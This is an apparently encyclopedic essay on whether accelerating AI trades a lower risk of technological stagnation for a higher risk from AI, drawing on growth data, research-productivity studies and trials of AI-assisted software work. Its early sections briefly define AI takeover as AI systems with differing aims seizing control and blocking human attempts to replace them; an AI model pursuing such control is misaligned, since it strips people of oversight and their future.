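# Accelerating AI: the risk of technological stagnation against the risk from AI

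## The question and the terms it needs

Accelerating AI means making artificial intelligence reach a given level of capability sooner. Philosophers, economists and forecasters who study the long-term future disagree about whether this would make civilisation safer, and much of their disagreement concerns two dangers. The first is technological stagnation, in which technology almost stops improving for centuries, leaving humanity exposed to threats it could otherwise have learned to handle. The second is that advanced AI ends human control of the future, or human life. Faster AI may make stagnation less likely and a catastrophe from AI more likely, so judging whether acceleration would make civilisation safer requires some estimate of both risks.

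In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill asks whether it is good or bad to accelerate AI development, and answers that he just doesn't know (p. 224). The book is about the moral claims of people who will live centuries or millennia from now. He writes that acceleration "could help reduce the risk of technological stagnation". (Eli Lifland, a forecaster, quotes the passage with cuts in his review, *My take on What We Owe the Future*.) The case against acceleration rests on the danger of AI takeover, discussed earlier in the book, in which AI systems gain control of civilisation. MacAskill distinguishes takeover from extinction because the AI systems would carry on a civilisation of some kind, and he calls it an open question how good that civilisation would be.

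Lifland thinks speeding up AI is bad and speeding up technology in general is roughly neutral. He and MacAskill start from very different probabilities. In 2022, MacAskill put the probability of AI takeover this century at about 3 percent and of stagnation at 35 percent, while Lifland puts them at 35 percent and 5 percent. MacAskill has since told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he has really changed his view of how soon human-level AI could come.

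### Stagnation, acceleration and catastrophe

*Technological stagnation* is a long period in which technology and output per person grow very slowly or not at all, for reasons other than a global catastrophe. The world would have stagnated if people in 2200 had the same incomes, types of aircraft and fatal diseases as people in 2100, with no great war or plague in between. A recession or a weak decade is far too short to count.

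*Accelerating AI* means developing AI systems sooner than would otherwise happen. If a laboratory finishes a system in 2030 instead of 2031, it has accelerated AI by a year, regardless of the system's purpose or safety.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by automating most research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, considers AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

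*AI takeover* happens when AI systems whose aims differ from people's gain lasting control of civilisation, for example by running the world's factories, power grids and armies and blocking every human attempt to replace them. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that could never fall. MacAskill's remark about the surviving civilisation leaves room for doubt about whether every takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Lifland thinks the doubt hardly matters in practice, because nearly all takeovers by AI with the wrong aims would either kill everyone or destroy humanity's potential just as thoroughly.

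### The argument for speed

In premises, the argument from stagnation runs as follows.

1. Without transformative AI, technological stagnation is likely.
2. The stagnation would last a long time, and civilisation would be in danger while it lasted.
3. Transformative AI would prevent it.
4. AI that comes earlier would prevent it more surely than AI that comes later.

If all four hold, faster AI development lowers the danger from stagnation. Whether faster development is good on balance also depends on its other effects.

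*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical essay on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that MacAskill expects stagnation because innovation gets harder as it proceeds and fertility falls as countries grow richer. If each advance takes more research than the last, technology keeps its pace only while research effort grows. Once population levels off or shrinks, the supply of researchers must eventually stop growing too, and progress slows. AI that did research would break the link between progress and the number of people. Lifland objects that human cloning and genetic enhancement could also break it. He argues that they are already feasible or close to it and are held back mainly by taboo, and that a country that saw stagnation coming would have strong reasons to try them.

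MacAskill thinks stagnation could last for centuries or millennia, though he grants that a single country restarting progress at one time would be enough to end it. Much of the world already shares one culture, and that culture might turn against science. A shrinking population would make it harder for an unusual society to restart growth, and repeated catastrophes might set back each recovery. Lifland finds repeated catastrophes the most plausible of these causes, but concludes that people should work on preventing catastrophes, or on rebuilding after them, before they worry about the pace of technology.

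*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a short forum post, argues that technological stagnation can be dangerous because society keeps changing even when technology does not. Its example is the campaign against nuclear power. Economies kept growing and needed electricity, so delaying nuclear plants meant burning more coal. The post does not endorse acceleration, however. It calls the choice "a risk-risk tradeoff" and allows that someone could accept this argument and still want to shut AI development down.

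*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* makes the boldest version of the claim that only AI can prevent stagnation. It is addressed to longtermists, who hold that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority. The essay describes a humanity that never builds advanced AI because it fears the risk. People live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well off as today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills them, and they achieve perhaps a billionth of the value they could have. The essay counts this as an existential catastrophe, with a loss in the same range as extinction. It assumes the figure of a billionth, and also that space settlement and defence against asteroids are practically out of reach without advanced AI. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay against building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work), disputes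 that such AI is needed. It argues that human scientists using narrower AI tools could already speed up medicine and physics a great deal. It concedes that cures would come later this way and calls that "a real cost".

The fourth premise has the least support. According to the essay for longtermists, a pause in AI research would make stagnation more likely, but the essay gives no estimate of the effect's size and little explanation of how it would happen. A pause might become a permanent ban, or the research workforce might shrink before AI is ready to take over its work. Without some mechanism of this kind, the argument gives no reason to prefer AI in 2035 to AI in 2045.

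### The reply

Critics of acceleration answer with premises of their own.

1. Transformative AI may cause an existential catastrophe, for example through AI takeover.
2. Developing AI faster raises the chance that it does.
3. That increase outweighs whatever speed takes off the danger from stagnation.

Faster AI progress plausibly raises the danger if researchers need time to learn how to make AI safe. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects the reasons some people doubt this. Fast progress now might make later progress smoother, or force it to be slower. Safety research might also be most useful just before dangerous systems exist, in which case extra time years earlier would help little.

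For the final premise, many writers rely on a comparison called astronomical waste. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a forum post, argues that an existential catastrophe would wipe out nearly all the value of the future, whereas faster progress only brings a good future forward by a few years, so even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than a large gain in speed. This is a strong reply to someone who wants AI's benefits sooner. It is a much weaker reply to MacAskill's worry, because a stagnation that never ended, or that ended in extinction, would also wipe out most of the value of the future. Since the two losses would be roughly the same size, the remaining task is to compare how much a given speed-up lowers the chance of losing the future to stagnation with how much it raises the chance of losing it to AI.

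Another post, *Why I reject the longtermist argument*, defends acceleration by rejecting the comparison altogether. It argues that analysts struggle to predict a policy's effects over twenty or thirty years, so nobody can credibly claim to know them over billions of years, and policy choices should rest on short-term consequences. This may be a reasonable way to think about AI policy, but anyone who adopts it must also give up the argument from stagnation, or at least the version based on effects centuries from now.

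### Risk that builds up and risk that comes at once

The two dangers behave differently over time, so comparing them takes a few more terms. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is, for illustration, a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − 0.999^*T*, or about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a millennium.

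*State risk* grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Living alongside large nuclear arsenals for twenty years, for example, carries about twice the risk of doing so for ten. *Step risk*, which some economists call transition risk, is the risk of moving to a new technology, such as the danger in first deploying an AI system powerful enough to take over. Waiting does not in itself add to step risk, and it reduces that risk if people use the time to prepare. Moving faster therefore reduces state risk by shortening the exposure, but tends to raise step risk by leaving less time to prepare.

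The *time of perils* is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will be very low later if we survive. Engineered pandemics, for instance, might threaten everyone for a century, until defences become good enough to end the threat. Growth economists have built models in which the hazard rate rises with technology and then falls. Much of the argument for speed depends on this pattern. If a more advanced civilisation is much safer, then stagnation keeps humanity in the dangerous period and faster progress shortens it. If the hazard rate stayed high at every level of technology, getting past the present level sooner would make humanity little safer.

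These terms also help to separate a temporary slowdown from a permanent one. A temporary slowdown deprives people of progress in the meantime and adds the state risk of the extra years. A permanent slowdown that prevents humanity from achieving most of what it could have is an existential catastrophe by definition. MacAskill blurs the line a little by working with an average. He notes that even if stagnation were 90 percent likely to last only a couple of centuries, a 10 percent chance of ten thousand years would raise its expected length above a thousand years. The arithmetic is right (200 and 10,000 years, in those proportions, average 1,180), but the very long cases add less danger than their length suggests, because civilisation can perish only once. At the illustrative hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent over two centuries and nearly 100 percent over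 ten thousand years, which gives a weighted average of about 26 percent. For a stagnation of exactly 1,180 years, the chance would be 69 percent.

Bringing AI forward by a year is also different from having AI at all, though advocates of speed sometimes treat the two as the same. If a world without transformative AI were certain to stagnate forever, having AI at some point would be worth almost everything. But getting it a year sooner would improve safety in only two ways. It would remove one year of state risk, which is 0.1 percentage points at the illustrative rate, and add any reduction in the chance that AI never arrives. If the same acceleration raised the chance of AI takeover by more than these two benefits combined, and the losses were equally bad, speeding up would be a mistake even for someone who thinks a future without AI is hopeless.

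### Who argues what in public

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, is probably the best-known advocate of the argument from stagnation. He restated it in a *New York Times* interview with Ross Douthat, published on 26 June 2025. A blog post, *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), reproduces long extracts. The stagnation Thiel describes is milder than MacAskill's. He told Douthat that he had never claimed stagnation was absolute, that change accelerated from 1750 to 1970 and then slowed in most fields, and that computing was always an exception. The danger he describes is political. He argues that a middle class stops being one when it no longer expects its children to do better, that institutions built for growth then fail, and that society "unravels".

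*Occidentul nu moare de prea multă tehnologie. Ci de prea puțin viitor*, a commentary in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul on a later conversation with Thiel, offers the hypothesis that when the economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, and politics becomes a permanent quarrel over who gets what. It adds that migration, social media and cultural change also polarise people.

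Thiel accepts that the world has slowed down and that this is dangerous, but he is not sure that AI would be enough to end the stagnation. He backs it because he sees few alternatives. "It's the only thing we have," he told Douthat, and "If all we have is A.I., I will take it." He acknowledged that the technology has dangers. He put its importance at about that of the internet in the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps 1 percent to yearly GDP growth for ten or fifteen years. AI on that scale would fall well short of transformative.

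Thiel was still making the case a year later at the Aspen Ideas Festival, where he blamed decades of technological stagnation for the instability of Western politics, as Walters (2026) reported for CNN in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. He also attacked Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical had called for more international regulation of AI. Thiel argued that Americans might heed the pope and the Chinese would not. That argument is about rivalry between states and doesn't depend on whether technology is stagnating.

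The opponents of speed have less in common with one another. The pope wants international rules, Keep The Future Human argues for powerful tools without general intelligence, and Lifland objects to acceleration because he thinks an AI takeover is likely and stagnation unlikely. Others dispute Thiel's diagnosis of stagnation. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a rejoinder on a University of Washington site, argues that the past fifty years were not stagnant, because small advances and new combinations of old ones often add up to transformative change.

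## Growth and population records: is technological progress slowing?

The argument from stagnation begins with the claim that technology would almost stop improving if people never built transformative AI. Economists can't observe such a future, but they have records of how fast technology has improved and how much research that took. They usually measure technology by *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a car factory makes 2 percent more cars than last year with the same workers and machines, its total factor productivity has risen 2 percent.

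### The slowdown after 2007

The official American figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), cover private businesses outside farming and go back to 1987.

| Period | Total factor productivity, % a year | Output per hour worked, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 2025 alone | 0.8 | 2.2 |
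| 1987–2025 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Growth in total factor productivity more than halved after 2007 and has since recovered more than half of the loss. The rate for 2019–2025 is slightly above the average for the whole period, so it is hard to argue from these numbers alone that American technological progress is stopping. Over a century, even the 2007–2019 rate of 0.6 percent a year would raise productivity to 1.8 times its present level, while the 2000–2007 rate would raise it to 3.6 times. That difference would matter a great deal to the people living then, but the stagnation that worries MacAskill requires growth to fall far below 0.6 percent.

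We can learn almost nothing about the trend from a single year. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, an online copy of the same series, total factor productivity rose 3.9 percent in 2021, fell 1.1 percent in 2022, and rose 1.6, 1.5 and 0.8 percent in the next three years. Claims of a revival have the same problem. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) said that growth had strengthened after an unstable start to 2025. Then in June the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of growth in output per hour for the first quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent, as Quartz (2026) reported. Neither estimate is much evidence about technology, because output per hour also depends on how much equipment each worker has.

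### How much research progress takes

A steady growth rate can hide a growing difficulty if sustaining it takes more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for this by measuring *research productivity*, the rate of technological progress divided by the research effort spent on it. If ten researchers used to improve a product by 2 percent a year and the same improvement now takes a hundred, research productivity has fallen by a factor of ten.

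The four economists mostly measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This method also allows for the possibility that firms hire the best people first, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total. The economists chose a measure of progress to suit each field, such as transistors on a chip or bushels per acre. For diseases, they compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of publications or clinical trials. The figures in this table come from their working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), which describes the measurements at length.

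| Field | Years | Rise in research effort (factor) | Fall in research productivity (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9 | 5 |
| Cancer, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14 | 5 |
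| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Whole US economy | since the 1930s | 23 | 41 |

Chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, or grew roughly 35 percent a year, so research productivity fell only because research effort increased. It fell by a factor of 18, or by a factor of 8 on the most conservative count of whose research to include.

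Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For crops, the choice of which research to count matters more. The table includes only research on better seeds. With research on herbicides and pesticides included, research productivity for corn falls by a factor of 12 rather than 52, and for cotton it rises.

The medical results are the least reliable. Research productivity in new drugs fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007 and then partly recovered. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, which suggests that discoveries in a field can get easier for a while. Each cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. But if one counts all cancer publications instead of trials, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

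Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly listed American companies to see whether these fields were typical. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of their sample, by around 10 percent a year on average. Listed companies that report research spending are mostly large manufacturers, so the sample is a useful check on the case studies but doesn't represent the whole economy.

For the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by a little over 5 percent a year, which halves it about every 13 years. The United States therefore had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity reflects the 23-fold rise in effort, since growth in total factor productivity slowed by less than a factor of two over the same eighty years. Growth has thus been fairly stable while the research effort needed to sustain it has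 risen rapidly, and the worry about stagnation is about what happens when people can no longer supply that effort.

It is less clear why research productivity is falling. One explanation is that later researchers have more to learn before they reach the frontier. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now get their first patent at an older age and work in larger teams. They also mention that established firms may be spending more of their research budgets on defending their market position. If so, business incentives would explain part of the fall, and better policy might reverse that part.

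### What counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the answer depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and his co-authors count an idea as a fixed percentage increase in chip density. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because the number of transistors added per year grew over a million-fold while research effort grew only 18-fold.

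Guzey and colleagues also found that the economists used different units in different fields. The economists measured crop yields in percentages, even though yields grew linearly, but measured medical progress in years of life on the grounds that life expectancy tends to rise linearly. Choosing the unit to fit the trend makes the output of ideas look constant whatever happens, so research productivity has to fall whenever the number of researchers rises. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 1.9 with percentages and risen by a factor of 1.2 with a logarithmic unit.

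This is a fair criticism of the medical results and of the word "ideas". It weakens the argument about stagnation much less, because that argument concerns percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title. That is the right question for judging stagnation, and their answer holds up for chips, most crops and the whole economy.

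### New fields

Studies of single fields miss the opening of new ones. An economist in 1900 might have studied mechanical gears, found progress slowing, and been unable to foresee the transistor. Lifland similarly argues in *My take on What We Owe the Future* that research runs into diminishing returns within one approach, and then a new approach brings new easy discoveries. His example is deep learning, where researchers quickly found large improvements after the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, such as prompting a model to reason in steps.

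In an interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, Nicholas Bloom, the study's lead author, calls it pretty obvious that individual areas slow down and asks whether enough new fields are appearing to offset that. He answers with figures for the whole economy, which cover every field that has opened since the 1930s, including semiconductors and the internet. Together, those fields did not prevent the 41-fold fall.

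The evidence from Bloom and colleagues does not rule out the possibility that almost all the extra researchers went into refining existing products, while a small and constant number kept founding new fields as productively as ever. They raise this possibility but think it unlikely, because they know of no growth model in which a growing population would behave that way.

### Mismeasured digital output

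How well economy-wide data can show whether technological progress is slowing depends on how well total factor productivity measures technology, and Guzey and colleagues think it is a terrible measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that, besides technology, it reflects economies of scale, gains in efficiency and the movement of resources between firms. If workers leave a badly run company for a well-run one, total factor productivity rises even though nobody has invented anything.

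Lifland worries more about what the statistics leave out. Many of the most talented people write software, and much of what they produce is free or nearly free, so it barely shows up in GDP. He expects that many highly productive people would rather lose half their salary than the internet. He adds that research can take a long time to affect GDP.

To explain the whole slowdown, from 1.3 percent in 2000–2007 to 0.6 percent in 2007–2019, unmeasured output would have to grow by an extra 0.7 percent of total output every year for twelve years. By 2019 that would come to about 9 percent of what American businesses produce, on top of anything statisticians were already missing before 2007. This isn't absurd, given how much people value the internet. But earlier statisticians missed a lot too. MacAskill argues that GDP probably understated progress by more before 1970 than it does now, and if he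 is right, correcting the figures would make the slowdown look larger. Lifland isn't convinced, and guesses that the internet brought a bigger unmeasured gain than the telephone and other earlier inventions did.

The two also disagree about the longer record. MacAskill estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed level or declined a bit, so research productivity has fallen at least 500-fold. Lifland accepts the rise in effort, but thinks true productivity growth may have risen between 5-fold and 50-fold without this appearing in the statistics. The fall in research productivity would then be between 10-fold and 100-fold.

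Even his low figure looks too high for the economy as a whole. If measured growth is about 1 percent a year and true growth is five times that, technology has been doubling every 14 years. That may be true of computing, but it isn't true of housing, schools or transport, which take up much of what people spend. And a 10-fold fall in research productivity would still mean research is getting harder.

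### The growth equation

*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* is both the title and the thesis of an essay that defends Bloom's findings against some of the people who cite them. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* accepts that research productivity falls and denies that this alone brings growth to an end. An equation from growth economics shows what else has to happen:

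growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort, and *α* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent *β* measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If *β* is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever, as many standard growth models assume. If *β* is 3, each researcher contributes an eighth as much to the growth rate once technology has doubled.

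For the growth rate to stay constant, so must the right-hand side of the equation. Each time *A* grows by 1 percent, *A*^(−*β*) shrinks by about *β* percent, so *S* must grow by about *β* percent to offset this. In the long run, the growth rate of technology therefore equals the growth rate of *S* divided by *β*.

Bloom and colleagues estimate *β* at 3.4 for the American economy and at only 0.2 for computer chips, so each one percent improvement in chips made the next only slightly harder. Research productivity in chips still fell 18-fold because firms kept expanding their research and chips improved enormously.

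Take *β* = 3 as a round number for the economy. If research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology grows 4/3, or about 1.33 percent a year. Now suppose that effort stops growing and stays at its current level, which may still be very high. Progress continues to make further progress harder, with no extra researchers to compensate. If growth was *g* when effort levelled off, then *t* years later it is

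*g* / (1 + *βgt*)

With *g* at 1.33 percent and *β* at 3, growth falls to 0.44 percent after fifty years, 0.27 percent after a century and 0.15 percent after two centuries, but never reaches zero. Technology improves by 71 percent over the first century, whereas it would have nearly quadrupled if research had kept growing.

The same arithmetic makes the measurement dispute less important. Suppose the statistics miss half of all progress, so that technology has actually been growing 2.67 percent a year. If that took 4 percent annual growth in research, *β* is 1.5 rather than 3. A century after research effort levels off, growth has fallen to 0.53 percent, which is twice the earlier figure but still a fall of four-fifths. As long as the economy starts out at its long-run growth rate, the proportional fall depends only on how fast research effort had been growing before.

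The equation can also account for new fields. Suppose one discovery made all research twice as productive, which doubles *α*. Growth would double immediately, then gradually fall back as the new discoveries ran out. With *β* = 3 and the same path of research effort, the level of technology would end up about 26 percent higher than without the discovery. To sustain growth this way, people would have to keep making discoveries of that size.

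Research effort can keep growing only if the population grows or a larger share of it works in research, and that share cannot rise forever. Bloom's co-author Charles I. Jones estimates by growth accounting that temporary changes of this kind produced 1.7 percentage points of the roughly 2 percent yearly growth in American incomes since the 1950s, according to the blog post *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*. Once those changes run out, about 0.3 percent a year would remain.

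### A shrinking population

Most growth models assume that population is constant or growing, and forecasters used to expect world population to settle at 8 or 10 billion. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) considers what happens if it declines permanently. Under that assumption, the standard models no longer predict exponential growth. Instead, living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes.

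With *β* still at 3 in the equation and growth starting at 1.33 percent, suppose research effort shrinks by 1 percent a year along with the population. After a century, technology is growing at only 0.14 percent a year. However long people wait, it never gets more than 71 percent better than when the decline began, because research effort fades faster than the remaining researchers can add to knowledge. The Yale economist Sam Kortum discussed the paper at a conference in June 2022. In slides that share its title, *The End of Economic Growth?* (Kortum, 2022), he imagines the last million people on Earth and isn't sure he cares if they are only 2.7 times richer than us.

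Jones also finds that even the best policies can end in the same trap if governments are slow to adopt them.

Birth rates already point towards population decline in much of the world. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without immigration. In his slides for the same conference, Jones gave figures of 1.8 for the United States and 1.7 for high-income countries as a group. In its 2024 projections, the United Nations put the world average at about 2.3 and expected world population to peak in the mid-2080s at around 10.3 billion, then decline slowly. Projections that far ahead depend heavily on future birth rates in Africa and on whether countries now below replacement stay there.

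Research effort need not peak when population does, because many people who could do research never get the chance. Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor for so long and because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. Suppose better schooling and fairer hiring eventually made research effort five times as large. *S* could then grow at 4 percent a year for about forty more years with a constant population. The delay may well be longer, since research is still a rare occupation even in rich countries. But this source of growth also runs out once everyone with the talent has the opportunity.

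High-fertility groups could also reverse population decline. Large families are the norm in some communities even where average fertility is low, and if their children keep the same habits, these communities will make up a growing share of the population. A group of one million people that doubles every thirty years has about a billion members after three centuries. World population would then shrink for some time and start growing again, perhaps long before humanity came close to extinction.

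This is a good objection to predictions of a permanent decline, but a weaker one to predictions of a long decline. Some children leave such groups, and birth rates within them may fall as they have almost everywhere else. A recovery that depends on these groups would also need their descendants to take up science while continuing to have large families, and nobody knows how often the two would go together. The Amish, for instance, have large families but usually end formal schooling after the eighth grade.

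### Reaching a century ahead

The records cover a period in which American research effort grew by about 4 percent a year. They include no modern economy whose research effort stayed constant for a century, so any forecast of that case relies on the equation. The extrapolation is fairly modest, though, because in the example with constant effort, technology improves by only 71 percent over the century, less than it improved between the 1930s and the 2010s. The forecast will be roughly right if research gets harder with further improvement at about the rate it did before.

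Research effort is much harder to predict because it depends on birth rates, schooling, government budgets and the choices of countries that are still poor, and small differences in timing greatly change the result for this century. With *β* = 3 and initial growth of 1.33 percent a year, technology would be growing about 0.34 percent a year in 2100 if research effort had stopped growing in 2026, which many people would call stagnation. If effort instead keeps growing at 4 percent a year until 2085, around when the United Nations expects population to peak, the rate in 2100 is still 0.83 percent, higher than the American rate for 2007–2019. On this evidence, stagnation without AI is a more serious prospect for the twenty-second century than for the twenty-first.

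## Experiments and company data: does AI speed up research?

If the number of human researchers stops growing, AI might supply the extra research effort. Effort from people and machines counts the same in the growth equation, so AI could prevent stagnation if it kept raising the total. Researchers have begun to measure how much effort AI adds, mostly in software.

### The bottleneck argument

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work instantly while the other 20 days stay as they were. Research is then at most five times as fast. Making the AI even better at the same tasks adds nothing, since they already take no time. More generally, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

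1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI doubles the speed of the 80 percent, research becomes 1.67 times as fast. If it does 95 percent of the work instantly, research becomes 20 times as fast, so most of the potential gain comes from automating the last few steps.

Some of those steps need human judgement, such as choosing a question or deciding whether a surprising result is real. Others are physical. A trial of a heart drug may have to follow patients for years, and a crop breeder has to wait for plants to grow. The factor of five also assumes that researchers can move into the remaining steps when AI takes over their old ones, but a programmer can't necessarily run a clinical trial.

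A fivefold rise in research effort would still replace about forty years of growth in the number of researchers, like the fivefold rise from better schooling and fairer hiring. But the rise would happen only once. With *β* at 3, technology would end up about 71 percent more advanced than without AI, and growth would then slow as before. To replace 4 percent annual growth in researchers permanently, AI would have to keep taking over more of the work, halving the human share about every 17 years, from 20 percent to 10 and then to 5. If AI and robots could do every step, this limit would disappear, and research effort could grow as fast as the world built computers and machines.

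### Trials with software developers

Most of the evidence is about software developers, who took up AI tools early and keep detailed records of their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

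Tasks took developers 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20 percent. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the original trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

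METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the people who expect the most from AI increasingly refuse to work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. AI has probably gone from slowing these developers down to speeding them up, but the trials can't establish by how much.

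### Much more code, slightly more software

Company records cover more people over longer periods than experiments do, but they lack randomisation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, bundles of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

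Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, but part of that increase may not be due to AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain fell to a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows as developers gain experience with the tools.

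Code review also became a bottleneck at the company. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company responded by automating much of the work. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, although this is a crude test of quality. In this case, a step that seemed to depend on human reviewers could be partly automated too.

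The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged experiments with them, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even at this company, the gain was about 44 percent in newer parts of the code and a statistically insignificant 12 percent in parts from before 2022.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked output at stages closer to the end user. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

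| Measure of output | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code and released 30 percent more software. The three economists explain the difference by the human work that has to follow the writing of code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and anything below 1 puts a ceiling on what AI alone can add. For illustration, give AI output *X* and human effort *H* equal weight at one stage of production, which makes the stage's output

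(½ × *X*^(−3) + ½ × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling *X* raises output to 1.21, and unlimited *X* raises it only to 1.26. This ceiling is far lower than in the 100-day project example because here nobody moves from writing code to the stages that slow the work down. The ceiling would also rise if AI took over more of the human effort, as AI did with code review at the company He and colleagues studied.

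Consumers have shown little sign of benefiting so far. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

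*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives a still smaller estimate for a broader group of developers. Based on 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, it estimates that AI writes about 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and has raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6 percent. The dataset dates from January 2026, so it offers little evidence about the newest agents.

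### Anthropic's figures on its own research

AI companies have the most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research, and they choose what to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least collaborates, which means it does large pieces under close direction. It does not yet work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

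Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the rater is arguably not independent either, since it is Anthropic's own model.

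Even if the ratings are accurate, they don't measure speed. Suppose the 26 percent is a share of working time, Claude's part takes no time, and nothing else changes. By Amdahl's law, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because people still supervise those tasks, or higher, because Claude also helps with most of the others.

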